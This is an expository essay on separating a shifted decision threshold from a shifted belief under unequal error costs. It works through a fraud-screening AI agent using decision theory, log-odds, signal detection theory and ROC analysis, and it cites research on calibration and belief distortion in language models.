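# Telling a moved decision threshold from a moved belief when errors have unequal costs

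## How unequal error costs set a decision threshold

Many decisions are a choice between acting and not acting that depends on an uncertain fact. A doctor treats a patient who may not have the disease, or a bank refuses a payment that may be honest. Acting when one should not is a false positive, and failing to act when one should is a false negative. The two mistakes seldom cause equal losses. Decision theory separates the *credence*, which is the probability the decision-maker gives to the claim, from the *error costs*, which are the losses from each kind of mistake. A rational decision-maker becomes readier to act when the cost of a false negative rises and less ready when the cost of a false positive rises, even though the credence has not changed. But a person or a machine can also make the same new choice because the credence has changed, and an observer who sees only the choice may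 not be able to tell which happened.

### A payment with a 30% chance of fraud

Suppose an AI agent screens payments for a bank, blocking each one or letting it pass. Half of the payments it screens are fraudulent. At first, a wrongful block and a missed fraud each cost one unit. The agent estimates a 30% chance that a particular payment is fraudulent. Then the bank changes insurer, and a missed fraud now costs nine units, while a wrongful block still costs one.

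Write p for the agent's credence that the payment is fraudulent, cFP for the cost of a false positive and cFN for the cost of a false negative. Blocking is a mistake only if the payment is honest, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × cFP. Passing is a mistake only if the payment is fraudulent, so its expected cost is p × cFN. The agent should be indifferent where the two are equal:

(1 − p) × cFP = p × cFN

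Solving for p gives the *decision threshold*, the credence above which acting has the lower expected cost:

p* = cFP / (cFP + cFN)

With equal costs, the threshold is 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5. After the change of insurer, it is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. Before the change, blocking the 30% payment had an expected cost of 0.7 and passing it 0.3, so the agent let it pass. After the change, blocking still has an expected cost of 0.7, but passing has an expected cost of 2.7, so the agent blocks the payment even though its probability estimate is still 30%.

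*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) uses the same nine-to-one ratio in some of its prompts and pairs it with an equivalent bet. Blocking a payment is like taking a bet that gains nine points if the payment is fraudulent and loses one if it is honest. A gambler who cares only about average winnings takes that bet whenever the probability of fraud is above 10%.

In medicine, the rule goes back to Pauker and Kassirer. In their model, as restated in *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018), a doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating one who does not. This is the payment formula with different symbols, since B is what the doctor loses by failing to treat the sick and H is what the doctor loses by treating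 the healthy. Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for a doctor who can also order a test, one between withholding treatment and testing, and the other between testing and treating without testing.

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gave the rule its usual form in machine learning. One of its examples shows that a bank can rationally refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. In the example, refusing a fraudulent payment gains the bank $20, and refusing an honest customer loses it $20 because the customer is annoyed. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, and approving an honest one earns 2% of it. The cost of an error is the difference between the results of the right and wrong actions. For a $100 payment, a wrongful refusal therefore costs $22 and a missed fraud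 costs $120, so the bank should refuse the payment if the probability of fraud is above about 15%. For a $1,000 payment, the costs are $40 and $1,020, and the threshold falls below 4%. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so doubling both would not change the threshold.

The formula assumes that the probabilities and the values of the outcomes are independent, as Djulbegovic and colleagues state explicitly. Their example is recurrent blood clots. If the doctor counts a patient as diseased only once a new clot appears, and the new clot is also the harm that treatment should prevent, the formula counts the same event twice, as a probability and as a loss. A bank would make the same mistake if it called a payment fraudulent only when it lost money on it.

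### The same rule in log-odds

A change of scale shows more clearly where the costs enter. The *log-odds* of a credence is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). It is zero at 50%, negative below and positive above. Blocking has the lower expected cost when p/(1 − p) is greater than cFP/cFN, and by Bayes' rule the log-odds of the credence is itself a sum of two things: the log-odds before looking at the payment, and a term for the evidence. That term is the logarithm of how much more often such a payment turns up among frauds than among honest payments. So the agent should block when

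evidence + prior log-odds + ln(cFN/cFP) > 0

Brümmer and de Villiers (2011), in *The BOSARIS Toolkit*, write the decision rule for speaker-recognition software as an inequality, with the evidence on one side and the prior and the costs on the other.

In the payment example the prior log-odds is zero, because half of all payments are fraudulent. The evidence term is ln(0.3/0.7), or −0.85: payments like this one turn up three times among frauds for every seven times among honest payments. With equal costs the last term is zero, the sum is −0.85, and the payment passes. After the change of insurer the last term is ln 9, or 2.20. The sum becomes 1.35, and the agent blocks. The evidence term has not moved. (Signal detection theory describes the same switch as a change in the *criterion*, the strength of evidence at which an agent starts to act.)

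### Two agents that block the same payment

Two agents both let the payment pass before the change and block it afterwards. The first, the threshold-mover, still puts the chance of fraud at 30% but has lowered its threshold from 50% to 10%. The second, the belief-mover, still blocks only what it thinks more likely fraudulent than not, but it now puts the chance of fraud at 79%, though it has learned nothing new about the payment. It has added the 2.20 that belongs in the cost term to its log-odds of fraud, raising them to 1.35, or a probability of 79%.

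Since only the sum decides the choice, a belief-mover that shifts every payment by the same 2.20 can match the threshold-mover's choices throughout.

Engineers sometimes account for unequal error costs by deliberately shifting a model's probability estimates instead of its decision threshold. A standard learning algorithm in effect uses a threshold of 0.5, so they change the mix of examples it learns from. Elkan showed that keeping only a ninth of the legitimate payments in the training data makes a threshold of 0.5 equivalent to a threshold of 0.1 on the original data. If a payment had a 30% chance of being fraudulent, a model that fitted the reduced data perfectly would put that chance at 79%. Elkan advised against this method, mainly because rebalancing has little effect on the classifiers that standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods produce. He recommended training on the original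 data, estimating probabilities, and then applying the costs.

If the two agents block the same payments, it doesn't matter which one the bank has for this decision at these costs. The difference between them matters as soon as anything else depends on the 79%.

The agent may also use the same belief to decide whether to freeze the customer's account. If a wrongful freeze costs three units and a failure to freeze a fraudster's account costs one, the threshold for freezing is 3/(3 + 1), or 75%.

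| | Before the change | Threshold-mover, after | Belief-mover, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence in fraud | 30% | 30% | 79% |
| Threshold for blocking | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| Blocks the payment? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Freezes the account (threshold 75%)? | No | No | Yes |

If 30% is the right figure, freezing the account has an expected cost of 2.1 units, and leaving it open has an expected cost of 0.3. Someone who moved their belief instead of their threshold wrongly freezes the account, even though the error costs in this decision never changed.

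The bank could adjust its thresholds to suit the agent's new numbers, but someone would have to notice the error, have the true outcomes, and re-tune the threshold for every decision that uses the number. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) tests this kind of repair on models that predict the outcomes of actions, after training on comparisons between pairs of answers. It scores each model's decisions under a threshold chosen before that training, and again under one re-tuned for the changed model on cases with known answers. Re-tuning removes damage that comes only from the scale of the probabilities, as the belief-mover's does, but not damage with a deeper cause. The audit also shows why average error in the probabilities is a poor guide to harm. A small error changes the decision if it crosses the threshold, while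 a large one that stays on the same side may change nothing.

Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, note that a classifier's probabilities often go to a human reader or into another system. An investigator who receives a thousand payments marked 79% will expect about 790 frauds and find about 300. If a second system applies the 10% threshold, which reflects the nine-to-one costs, to probabilities already raised to reflect them, it will count those costs twice. It will then block any payment whose chance of fraud, on the evidence, is above roughly 1.2%.

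Bickel and Kim, in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, checked 14 months of forecasts at 42 places in the United States and found them biased towards rain, significantly so in the warm season. According to a passage quoted by Econlib, this kind of bias in commercial forecasts is "probably" deliberate, whereas the National Weather Service's figures are well calibrated. If forecasters raise the probability of rain because people resent an unexpected soaking more than an unneeded umbrella, they build one guess about error costs into a number that everyone uses. A farmer deciding whether to irrigate has quite different error costs, and cannot correct the forecast without knowing how much the probability was raised.

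A user with enough past cases can sometimes recover the probability behind a shifted forecast. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) gives an example in which a decision-maker learns from experience that a forecast of 0.4 really means 0.2 and that 0.6 means 0.8, and then stops taking the forecasts at face value. This works as long as the shift stays the same. If the agent's credences move whenever the costs do, the user has to learn a new correction after every change.

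### Accuracy, calibration and coherence

The belief-mover has gone wrong in some respects but not in others, and three terms help distinguish them. *Accuracy* is how close an agent's credences come to what actually happens, case by case. *Calibration* is a weaker property. If an agent is calibrated, about 30% of the payments to which it gives a 30% chance of fraud turn out to be fraudulent. *Coherence* here concerns the step from belief to action, and an agent is coherent if its action follows from its own credence and the stated costs.

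An agent can have any of these without the rest. Ferrer and Ramos point out that a system that always reports the base rate is perfectly calibrated but useless. In the payment example, an agent that answers "50%" to every payment is right on average, but it distinguishes frauds from honest payments no better than chance, and it blocks everything after the change of insurer. Ferrer and Ramos conclude that calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for useful probabilities, and they prefer scores that also reward an agent for separating the cases. Calibration does help when one party makes the forecast and another acts on it. *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2022) notes that a forecaster who also makes the decision can interpret the forecast however he likes and stay consistent, while two different parties need to speak "the same language".

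Whether a model acts on its stated beliefs is a separate question from whether those beliefs are calibrated. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) observe that a decision-maker may sincerely hold miscalibrated beliefs, and that a language model may state probabilities that have little to do with what governs its choices. Their test asks whether any roughly rational agent could hold the stated belief and act as the model does. If so, the model's actions should carry no information about the outcome beyond what is in the stated belief, and its choices should shift in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises.

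By these standards the belief-mover is coherent about the 30% payment, because it now puts the chance of fraud at 79% and blocks it. But it is not coherent about payments it rates between 10% and 50%, which it still passes even though it should block them under the new costs. Its probabilities are also no longer calibrated. These two faults cancel out in its choices, which is why they can match the threshold-mover's. It still ranks payments in the same order of suspicion as before, so its ability to tell the cases apart (its *sensitivity*, in signal detection terms) is intact. An agent that says 30%, knows the new costs and lets the payment pass may have an excellent belief, but its action does not follow from that belief.

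### What counts as distortion

*Belief distortion* is a change in credence caused by stakes that carry no information about the facts. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) measure this in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*. They first ask a model five times for a probability based on the evidence alone, and average the answers to get its *reference belief*. In a fresh conversation, they present the same evidence together with actions and costs, and the model gives both a choice and a probability. The distortion is the absolute difference between this probability and the reference belief. They compare it with how much the model's answers already vary between samples.

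A credence is distorted if the stakes moved it away from the model's own earlier answer, because nothing about the payment justified the change. This is true even if the new credence is more accurate, as it can be when the earlier figure was too low and the stakes pushed it up.

The word describes a change in a number. It does not imply that a system feels fear, pressure or anything else. "Belief" is meant in a similarly limited sense. Smolin and Wilder leave open whether language models have beliefs in the philosophers' sense and ask whether attributing one helps to predict behaviour. They put 16 differently worded questions about each case to a range of models and tried to predict some of the answers from a single number inferred from the others. The cases covered screening for kidney disease, a game of hidden roles and the results of social science experiments. For highly capable models,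 the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models, so talk of a moved belief is less secure for them.

A change in error costs can also be evidence about the case being judged. The bank's new insurer has no bearing on whether a given customer is a thief. But if the bank had raised the penalty for missed fraud because a gang had begun to target its customers, the new penalty would be evidence about the payments, and an agent that knew the reason would be right to raise its credence that a payment was fraudulent.

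## The signal-detection view that choices alone show what moved

Psychologists who study the senses met the same problem in people. If a listener starts saying "yes, I heard it" more often, the tone may have become easier to hear, or the listener may just have become more willing to say yes. Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists at the University of Michigan developed in the 1950s, distinguishes the two using only the listener's answers and a record of when a tone sounded. If the method carries over to AI agents, a bank could tell whether new error costs had changed its agent's threshold or its judgement just by looking at which payments the agent blocks.

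The bank would not have to rely on the agent's stated probabilities. Its losses come from the agent's choices, and the stated probabilities may have little to do with those choices.

### From a sensory threshold to a movable criterion

According to Galanter (1978), in *Applications of Two-Parameter Decision Theories in Psychology*, psychologists treated an observer's "yes" as a direct report of a state of mind for about seventy-five years after Gustav Fechner, the nineteenth-century founder of the field. They usually assumed that each sense has a fixed threshold, a level of stimulation below which a person perceives nothing. Unlike the decision threshold, this was supposed to be a property of the eye or ear that does not move when the costs of errors change. A person who said "yes" when nothing was there therefore had to be guessing, confused or lying. Experimenters included misleading trials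 to catch such people, mainly to decide which data were worth analysing.

The hit rate H is the share of signals that the observer says yes to, and the false-alarm rate FA is the share of blank trials that the observer says yes to. If the observer truly detects a share q of the signals and guesses "yes" on a share g of all the other trials, then FA = g and H = q + (1 − q)g. Solving for q gives (H − FA)/(1 − FA), the hit rate corrected for guessing.

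The signal-detection alternative came from engineering. According to Acoustics Today (2021), Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall wrote mathematical papers on ideal detectors at Michigan's Electronic Defense Group. Wilson Tanner applied their ideas to the senses, and John Swets and David Green extended them into a general theory, which they set out in a 1966 textbook.

Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954), in *The theory of signal detectability*, imagined an observer who receives a varying voltage for a fixed time and must decide whether it is noise alone or a signal plus noise. The best receiver computes the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the input is if a signal is present than if it is absent. The observer picks an operating level and says "yes" whenever the ratio exceeds it. The same receiver is best under every definition of "best" then in use. Only the operating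 level varies, depending on how common signals are, how many false alarms are tolerable, and how much each error matters. So when error costs change, an ideal observer has reason to change the operating level but not the way it computes the likelihood ratio.

Tanner (1961), in *Physiological Implications of Psychophysical Data*, reproduces Fox's short proof that this is the right design. In terms of payments, the bank lists every possible kind of payment and chooses which kinds to block. Blocking a kind adds to both the hit rate (H) and the false-alarm rate (FA). The bank wants to maximize H − W × FA, where W is the weight it puts on false alarms. The best choice is to block every kind whose own contribution to this total is positive and allow the rest. A kind contributes positively if its likelihood ratio is above W, meaning that it turns up more than W times as often among frauds as among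 honest payments.

The proof shows that however many details a payment has, only one number derived from them should affect the decision. It doesn't require the evidence to follow a bell curve or come from the senses, so a theory of detecting faint tones can also apply to an agent that reads transaction records.

In *The human use of information*, Tanner and Swets (1954) then asked whether people behave like such a detector. In two experiments, they found that people tend towards the behaviour that maximises expected gain. They also presented the theory to psychologists that year in *A decision-making theory of visual detection*, which deals with detecting lights against a uniformly lit background.

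### Two overlapping distributions

Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* sets out the standard model, in which each case gives the observer a single number, the strength of the evidence. This number is higher on average when there is something to detect, but it varies from case to case. Some of the variation comes from the world and some from the observer. With payments, much of it comes from the world, because some frauds look innocent and some honest customers shop at three in the morning.

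The model assumes that the evidence is normally distributed (a bell curve) among both frauds and honest payments, with the same standard deviation in each group. The sensitivity, d', is the distance between the two means in standard deviations. If the payment agent has a d' of 2 and zero on the scale is halfway between the means, honest payments centre on −1 and frauds on +1.

The agent blocks every payment whose evidence is above its criterion, c. If Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations, then

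H = Φ(d'/2 − c)

FA = Φ(−d'/2 − c)

With the criterion at zero, the average fraud lies one standard deviation above it and the average honest payment one standard deviation below, so the agent catches 84% of frauds and wrongly blocks 16% of honest payments.

Someone who sees only the choices has to work in the other direction. Write z(H) for the number of standard deviations that corresponds to a share H, so that z undoes Φ. Then

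d' = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

There are two measured rates and two unknowns, so each pair of rates gives exactly one sensitivity and one criterion. A negative c means that the agent leans towards blocking. (Landy measures the criterion from the mean of the noise, which makes it larger by d'/2.)

The analysis assumes normal distributions, but Tanner points out that it also works for any evidence that an order-preserving change of scale can make normal. Choices depend only on which cases fall above the criterion, and such a change does not alter that.

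### Where the criterion should go

Under this model, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for a payment with evidence x is d' × x, which is the evidence term in the log-odds rule for the bank's decision. The payment with a 30% chance of fraud had an evidence term of −0.85, so for an agent with a d' of 2 it lies at x = −0.42, slightly on the honest side of the midpoint.

By convention, β is the likelihood ratio at the criterion, so ln β = d' × c. The bank should block when the evidence, the prior log-odds and ln(cFN/cFP) add up to more than zero. Moving the last two to the other side gives the best criterion:

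ln β* = ln[P(no)/P(yes)] + ln(cFP/cFN)

c* = ln β*/d'

Here P(yes) is the share of cases that call for action and P(no) is the share that do not. Half of the bank's payments are fraudulent, so the first term is zero. With equal costs, the second term is also zero, and the best criterion is 0. When a missed fraud costs nine times as much as a wrongful block, ln β* is ln(1/9), or −2.20, and c* is −1.10. The 30% payment, at −0.42, falls below the old criterion but above the new one.

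The agent now catches 98% of frauds and wrongly blocks 54% of honest payments. At the new costs, the bank loses about 35 units per hundred payments with this criterion, whereas it would have lost about 79 with the old one.

Base rates and costs add in the formula, so they can cancel out. If only one payment in ten were fraudulent, the first term would be +2.20, and the best criterion at nine-to-one costs would return to 0. Landy notes that baggage screeners and radiologists face similar opposing pressures. They should act on slight evidence because missing a bomb or tumour is so costly, but demand strong evidence because bombs and tumours are so rare.

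The division by d' means that an agent with weaker evidence should move its criterion further. At nine-to-one costs, an agent with a d' of 1 should set its criterion at −2.20, which blocks more than 99% of frauds and 96% of honest payments. A very large shift therefore does not by itself show that the agent has overreacted, because blocking nearly everything can be the right response for an agent that can barely tell the cases apart.

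### Both points on one curve

A receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve, plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible criterion. In this model the curve is H = Φ(d' + z(FA)). Each value of d' has its own curve, and changing the criterion moves the agent along it. For the payment agent, with a d' of 2 and half of the payments fraudulent, the best criterion at five cost ratios gives these points:

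| Cost of a missed fraud : cost of a wrongful block | c* | False-alarm rate | Hit rate | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 9 | +1.10 | 0.02 | 0.46 | 72% |
| 1 : 3 | +0.55 | 0.06 | 0.67 | 81% |
| 1 : 1 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 84% |
| 3 : 1 | −0.55 | 0.33 | 0.94 | 81% |
| 9 : 1 | −1.10 | 0.54 | 0.98 | 72% |

All five points lie on the same curve, which is easiest to see after converting the rates to z-scores. At equal costs, z(FA) is −1.00 and z(H) is 1.00. At nine to one, they are 0.10 and 2.10. Both rise by 1.10, so their difference stays at 2.00. On z-score axes, the curve is a straight line with a slope of one.

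Simpler measures are misleading in this case. The agent has the same evidence about every payment after the costs change as it had before. But its share of correct decisions falls from 84% to 72%, which looks like a loss of ability, while its hit rate corrected for guessing rises from 81% to 96%, which looks like a gain.

### Why payoffs were the decisive test

In the basic experiment Galanter describes, an observer has two keys, "yes" and "no". On each trial a weak tone either sounds or does not, in an irregular order. In one version every right answer earns a dollar and every wrong one loses a dollar. In another, a hit earns a dollar and a false alarm brings only a tiny fine. In a third, a hit earns ten cents and a false alarm costs a dollar. The tone is the same in all three, so if the answers change, the payoffs must have changed them.

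Sensory threshold theory and signal detection theory can both explain why generous payoffs produce more hits and more false alarms, but they predict different numbers of extra hits for the same increase in false alarms. Under threshold theory, the payment agent's 84% hits and 16% false alarms would mean that it truly detects 81% of frauds. If it then guessed more freely, until it blocked 54% of honest payments, its hit rate should rise to 91%. Signal detection theory predicts 98%. On that theory, lowering the criterion makes the agent block 45% of the honest payments it used to pass and 89% of the frauds it used to pass, whereas random guessing would block the same share of each.

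If there were a fixed threshold of the kind behind the guessing correction, the points would lie on a straight line on ordinary axes and a bent one on z-score axes. Swets (1986), in *Form of Empirical ROCs in Discrimination and Diagnostic Tasks*, collected curves from experiments on vision, on memory for words and smells, and on learning in pigeons, and from practical fields such as medical imaging and weather forecasting. On z-score axes they were straight, and Swets knew of no data that supported another shape. (The slopes ran from about 0.5 to 1.5, which suggests that the two distributions often have unequal spreads.)

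Most of these curves came from confidence ratings, not from changed payoffs. In the earliest set, four people rated on a six-point scale how sure they were that they had seen a flash of light, over nearly 1,200 trials. The analysis treats each point on such a scale as a stricter or looser criterion. The collection is therefore strong evidence against a fixed sensory threshold, but weaker evidence about how payoffs affect an observer. Galanter's own plot helps with the question of payoffs because it shows one listener's task with a single signal under several payoff schemes, and treats the points as lying on one curve of equal sensitivity.

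The choice of theory still affects results. *Signal Detection Theoretic Estimates of the Murine Absolute Visual Threshold Are Independent of Decision Bias* (2024) measured the faintest light that mice can see. Estimates based on a sensory threshold depended on how ready a mouse was to respond, but the signal-detection estimates did not.

### The same experiment on an AI agent

To run the payoff experiment on the payment agent, the bank needs past payments that it knows to be fraudulent or legitimate. It shows the agent each payment at several cost ratios, such as the five in the table, and records whether the agent blocks it. Only the two cost figures change in the wording. The bank tells the agent the share of frauds and keeps it constant, because a change in the base rate would also move the best criterion. Any reason the bank gives for the costs should be unrelated to the payments, like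 the change of insurer.

The agent makes each judgement in a new conversation, so it cannot see its earlier verdicts or compare cost ratios. This is hard to do with people, because they remember their earlier judgements. A language model without stored memory can judge the same payment five times as if it were new each time.

The set of payments can mix blatant frauds with subtle ones. Landy explains that in experiments with signals of several strengths, each strength has its own hit rate and d', but all share the false-alarm rate from the cases with no signal. The observer, who does not know the strength in advance, can use only one criterion for them all. Calculating d' separately for blatant and subtle frauds would show whether higher costs had worsened the agent's judgement of only the subtle ones.

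The theory also predicts what the agent will do in a different task. Suppose the bank shows it two payments, one fraudulent and one honest, and asks which is the fraud. Willingness to block no longer matters, because the agent must pick one of them. The share of correct answers should equal the area under the ROC curve, which for a d' of 2 is 92%. A result far from that would suggest that the model does not fit this agent. (The task is not quite free of bias. Landy notes that people often favour the first or second position, so the bank should vary the order.)

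### How many cases the test needs

The measured rates are only estimates. If the true hit rate is H and the bank tests n frauds, the variance of the measured rate is H(1 − H)/n, as it would be for n tosses of a biased coin. Converting a rate to a z-score magnifies small errors by 1/φ(z), where φ(z) is the height of the normal curve at that point. The variance is therefore approximately

var z(H) ≈ H(1 − H)/(n × φ(z)²)

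The same formula applies to the false-alarm rate, with the number of honest payments in place of n. The variance of d' is the sum of the two.

With 150 frauds and 150 honest payments, a hit rate near 0.84 and a false-alarm rate near 0.16, each z-score has a variance of about 0.015. The standard error of d' is then about 0.17, which gives a 95% interval from roughly 1.7 to 2.3. The standard error of c is half as large, about 0.09, so a shift of 1.10 would be much larger than sampling error.

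It is harder to show that d' has stayed the same, especially when the cost ratio is extreme. Near a hit rate of 0.98, the normal curve is so low that small errors in the hit rate become large errors in d'. The standard error of d' at the nine-to-one point is about 0.27. If the errors in the two conditions were independent, the difference between the two values of d' would have a standard error of about 0.32, and the bank could easily miss a fall in sensitivity from 2 to 1.5. Reducing the standard error of the difference to 0.1 would take about 1,500 payments of each kind. Using the same payments in both conditions helps somewhat, since an unusually hard set is hard in both. A finding of "no significant change in d'" from a few dozen cases is very weak evidence that d' stayed the same.

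Running the agent several times on each payment can partly substitute for testing it on more payments. The repeats average out run-to-run variation in the agent's answers, so they add nothing if it gives the same answer every time. Ten runs on each of 150 frauds are also less informative than one run on each of 1,500, because repeating an unrepresentative set doesn't make it more representative.

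A measured rate of 0 or 1 is a separate problem because its z-score is infinite. Such rates are likely at extreme cost ratios. An agent with a true hit rate of 0.98 would catch all of 20 frauds about 67% of the time, and all of 150 about 5% of the time. Landy gives two remedies. A common one adds half a case to each of the two counts behind the rate. An observer with no false alarms and 20 correct rejections then has 0.5 and 20.5, and a correct-rejection rate of 97.6%. The other, which Hautus proposed in 1995 as less biased, adds half a case to all four counts, whether or not any rate is extreme. In Landy's example of 47 hits in 60 signal trials and 21 false alarms in 60 others, this lowers d' only from 1.17 to 1.15.

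The correction matters much more when a rate is extreme. Suppose an agent catches every fraud and blocks 54% of honest payments. Adding half a case to both the hits and the misses gives a d' of about 1.9 if the test has 20 frauds and about 2.6 if it has 150. The difference comes entirely from the number of frauds in the test. If sensitivity seems to change only at a cost ratio where the agent missed nothing, the bank should add harder frauds or choose a milder ratio before concluding that sensitivity changed.

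### From the numbers to what moved

People who use the theory conclude that if the criterion moves with the costs while d' stays the same, the agent has changed only its strategy. If d' changes, they conclude that the costs have altered how well the agent tells frauds from honest payments. An agent that blocked 54% of honest payments but only 93% of frauds at nine-to-one costs would have a d' of about 1.4. This would put it on a lower curve, so no choice of criterion on the old curve could explain its decisions.

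Swets argued that measuring accuracy and the criterion separately shows which of them a given factor affects. In *Signal Detection by Human Observers*, a summary of research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Swets, Shipley and colleagues wrote that the theory had produced methods for the "experimental separation" of the two effects. Galanter concluded that if the same observer answers differently under two payoff schemes, the difference reflects a change in bias, not in sensory ability.

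The best argument for this reading is that the model predicts many rates from few parameters. If the agent places its criterion optimally, d' = 2 alone determines all ten rates in the table of five cost ratios. According to Landy, people usually move their criterion in the right direction but not far enough, and in that case each cost ratio needs its own criterion. Even then, the model must fit ten rates with five criteria and one sensitivity, and it would probably not fit an agent whose discrimination changed with the costs.

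Galanter describes a school of thought, once called the "new look" in perception, which held that motives and other factors behind response bias can also change how a stimulus appears. By 1978 Galanter judged that it had failed to become a viable area of research. But a good fit to the signal-detection model does not rule the idea out. Tanner had warned that infinitely many models will fit any finite set of data, so new results can eliminate a model but never confirm it. Galanter also acknowledged that the basic experiment allows for only two quantities, sensitivity and a single measure of everything else that makes an observer readier to say yes. Galanter wrote that it would take more complex experiments to find out why the second quantity changes.

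## The objection that a moved belief can look like a moved threshold

When the payment agent's criterion falls and its d' stays at 2, the bank learns that the agent has become readier to block payments, but not why. A lower decision threshold would have this effect, but so would a belief in fraud that rose by the same amount for every payment.

### Why the choices are identical

Let L be the log-odds that the agent gives to fraud from the evidence and the base rate, and let t be its decision threshold in log-odds. The agent blocks a payment when L > t. The threshold-mover lowers its threshold by k, so it blocks when

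L > t − k

The belief-mover keeps its threshold and adds k to the log-odds of every payment, so it blocks when

L + k > t

These are the same inequality, so the two agents block exactly the same payments, whatever the bank presents, and have the same hit and false-alarm rates. Since d' and c depend only on those rates, they are identical too. The proof does not assume bell curves. Even after a million payments, the bank would know d' and c almost exactly but still could not tell which agent it had.

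At nine-to-one costs, k is 2.20, and the two agents treat a range of payments as follows:

| Chance of fraud on the evidence | Belief-mover's credence | Threshold-mover (blocks above 10%) | Belief-mover (blocks above 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 32% | Passes | Passes |
| 9% | 47% | Passes | Passes |
| 11% | 53% | Blocks | Blocks |
| 30% | 79% | Blocks | Blocks |
| 60% | 93% | Blocks | Blocks |

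In the bell-curve picture, the threshold-mover keeps the two curves in place and moves its criterion from 0 to −1.10. The belief-mover keeps its criterion at 0 and shifts both curves right by 1.10, so that honest payments centre on 0.10 and frauds on 2.10. Either way, the agent catches 98% of frauds and blocks 54% of honest payments. The formula for c gives −1.10 for both agents because it measures the criterion from the midpoint between the curves, which the belief-mover has shifted from 0 to 1.10.

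Any mixture of the two changes that adds up to 2.20 in log-odds leads to the same choices. For example, an agent might underreact to the new costs and lower its threshold only to 25%, a shift of 1.10, and also add 1.10 to its log-odds of fraud. It then makes the choices that are best for the bank, but it gives the 30% payment a 56% chance of being fraudulent.

### An agent that counts the costs twice

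Suppose the agent lowers its threshold to 10% and also adds the full 2.20 to the log-odds of every payment, so it counts the nine-to-one cost ratio twice. It then blocks when L + 2.20 > −2.20, or L > −4.39. Dividing by the d' of 2 gives a criterion of −2.20, with a hit rate of 0.999 and a false-alarm rate of 0.88. At the new costs, this agent loses the bank about 45 units per hundred payments, compared with 35 for an agent that counts the costs once.

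The bank can tell something is wrong only because it knows the costs. The same choices would be exactly right if a missed fraud cost 81 times as much as a wrongful block, so an observer who didn't know the costs would have no reason to suspect the agent.

Even with the figures, the bank cannot tell what caused the excess. The agent's beliefs may have moved, or it may weight missed frauds nine times more heavily than the bank told it to. It may also underrate its own evidence. An agent whose d' is 2 but which treats it as 1 would also put its criterion at −2.20. Comparing the criterion with its best value measures the total shift but does not separate these causes.

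### Motivated belief can produce a uniform shift

A belief that moves by the same amount for every case may sound contrived, but a standard economic model of motivated reasoning produces exactly that. Qiao (2026), in *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs*, builds on earlier work by Kovach. The model takes the probability of each possible state of the world, multiplies it by f(U), and rescales the results so that they add up to one. U is the utility that the agent gets in that state, and f is a positive function that rises with U. With only two states, the rescaling cancels out of the odds:

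distorted odds = undistorted odds × f(U₁)/f(U₂)

In log-odds, the distortion adds ln f(U₁) − ln f(U₂). This term depends on the payoffs but not on the evidence, so it is the same k for every payment with the same payoffs. A distortion of this kind does not change d', however large it is.

Because f rises with utility, the model describes wishful thinking. An agent that would rather its customers were honest would lower its credence in fraud. If f gave honesty nine times the weight of fraud, the agent's credence that the payment is fraudulent would fall from 30% to 4.5%. It would then let the payment pass even if it had correctly lowered its threshold to 10%, and its choices would look like those of an agent that had never heard about the new insurer. The belief-mover needs the opposite kind of function, one that gives more weight to the state the agent would like least, but the algebra is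 the same.

With more than two states, the shift may not be uniform. If large and small frauds have different payoffs, for example, the change in the total probability of fraud depends on whether a payment looks more like a large fraud or a small one.

Qiao also tested for motivated belief in 193 students. A computer secretly picked Urn X or Urn Y and showed them the colour of one ball from it, and they reported the probability that it had picked Urn X. They earned the same amount for either urn in one block of trials, but in the other they earned 25 tokens if it was Urn X and 5 if it was Urn Y. They chose no action, so a moved threshold could not explain a change in their answers. The unequal payoffs raised the reported probability of Urn X by 1.7 percentage points on average.

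Most of the problems gave two conflicting accounts of what the urns contained. More than 60% of the students seemed to average the two accounts, and their reports rose by only 0.5 points. About 17% seemed to adopt whichever account best fitted the ball they saw, and their reports rose by 8.4 points. In Qiao's model, a preference can make this second group switch accounts, shifting their beliefs abruptly by amounts that can vary from case to case. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that payoffs can move beliefs than that payoffs move beliefs uniformly.

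### An illusion that moves only the criterion

Vision researchers have the same difficulty with illusions. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, a line looks longer when the tails at its ends point outwards and shorter when they point inwards. Witt, Taylor and colleagues, in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*, simulated ten observers who had to say whether a line was long (7 cm) or short (5 cm). Each observer said "long" whenever a line seemed longer than 6 cm. The tails changed how long the line seemed but not this rule, so the bias was perceptual by construction. This bias changed c but not d'. When the researchers replaced the illusion with a moved decision rule, they got similar values of both.

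In the simulation, the apparent length of a line varied from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 1.2 cm. If outward tails add 0.8 cm to the apparent length of both lines, an observer calls 93% of the long lines and 43% of the short ones "long". An observer who sees no illusion but says "long" to any line that looks longer than 5.2 cm produces the same rates.

The match depends on both lines shifting equally. If the tails stretched each line by 13% of its own length, the longer line would gain more, and d' would be 1.88 with outward tails and 1.45 with inward ones. So d' can reveal a distortion that affects some cases more than others, but not the part that all cases share. (Colorado State University's *Demos and Code* lists a 2016 erratum to the paper. The algebra holds without the simulation.)

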